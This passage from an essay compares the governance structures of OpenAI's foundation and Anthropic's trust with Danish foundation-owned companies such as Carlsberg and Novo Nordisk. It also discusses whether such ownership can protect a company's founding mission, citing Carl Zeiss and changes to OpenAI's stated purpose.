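| Independence from management | Outsiders who choose their own successors | Mostly the company's own directors in October 2025 |
| Who can take the guardian to court | The company and large long-term shareholders | State attorneys general |

Each company could adopt parts of the other's structure. OpenAI's foundation would be a more credible overseer if most of its directors came from outside the company. Anthropic could let the trust fill the seventh seat without the committee's consent and give a public official the right to enforce the trust. These changes would require the people now in control to give up some of their power, which is probably why neither company has made them.

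### What Danish foundations show

Foundations have owned large businesses for more than a century, especially in Denmark, where they control Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The founder gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners and can't return the shares to the family. Its tasks are usually to look after the company and to spend the dividends on causes such as science.

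Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). Foundations kept their stakes longer than other owners did. Their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. One widely quoted estimate from this research gives a foundation-owned company a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. If the risk of failing to survive were the same every year, it would be about 1.3% a year for foundation-owned companies and 5.6% for others.

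Some of that gap must come from selection, because founders tend to leave foundations companies that are already large and profitable, and such companies last longer under any owner. The research is better evidence that foundation ownership doesn't ruin a business than that it helps one last. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed Danish companies owned by foundations performed about as well as others, even though no ordinary investor could threaten their managers with a takeover.

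A foundation can also act quickly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but controls about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, with the company losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded a new board. Within a month the chair and six other directors had left, and the foundation's chair had taken over the board. OpenAI's foundation has the legal power to do the same, while Anthropic's trust would need the nominating committee's help. But the Danish foundation acted to make the business compete harder, and no Danish case shows a foundation giving up a market to protect people outside the company.

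Carlsberg's history is a closer parallel to OpenAI's. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and its charter long required it to own more than half of the brewery. By 2007 the brewery wanted to make acquisitions that the foundation couldn't help finance without falling below that minimum. The foundation changed its charter so that it could own as little as a quarter of the shares, provided it kept a majority of the votes. It still controls Carlsberg. OpenAI likewise removed its limits on investor returns because it needed more capital than it could easily raise with them in place.

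### A company can outlive its purpose

Jacobsen wanted to make good beer and fund science, and selling more beer usually served both goals. An AI company with a safety mission may sometimes have to sell less. Thomsen's research measures how long companies survive and how stable their ownership is, not whether a foundation would refuse a profitable product. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's structure will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

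A company can remain under the same ownership without upholding its founder's principles. The physicist Ernst Abbe gave the German optics company Carl Zeiss to a foundation, whose 1896 statute protected workers' rights and forbade discrimination by origin or religion when choosing managers. The foundation has owned the company ever since, yet Zeiss used thousands of forced labourers during the Second World War, though no charter could have been expected to withstand a dictatorship.

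OpenAI has changed its stated purpose without any such coercion. Its tax filings used to describe the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its filing for 2024 left out both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The attorneys general had already written safety into the conditions of the restructuring when OpenAI submitted that filing in November 2025, so the filing doesn't define the company's legal duties. But the nonprofit was less than ten years old when its description of its mission changed.
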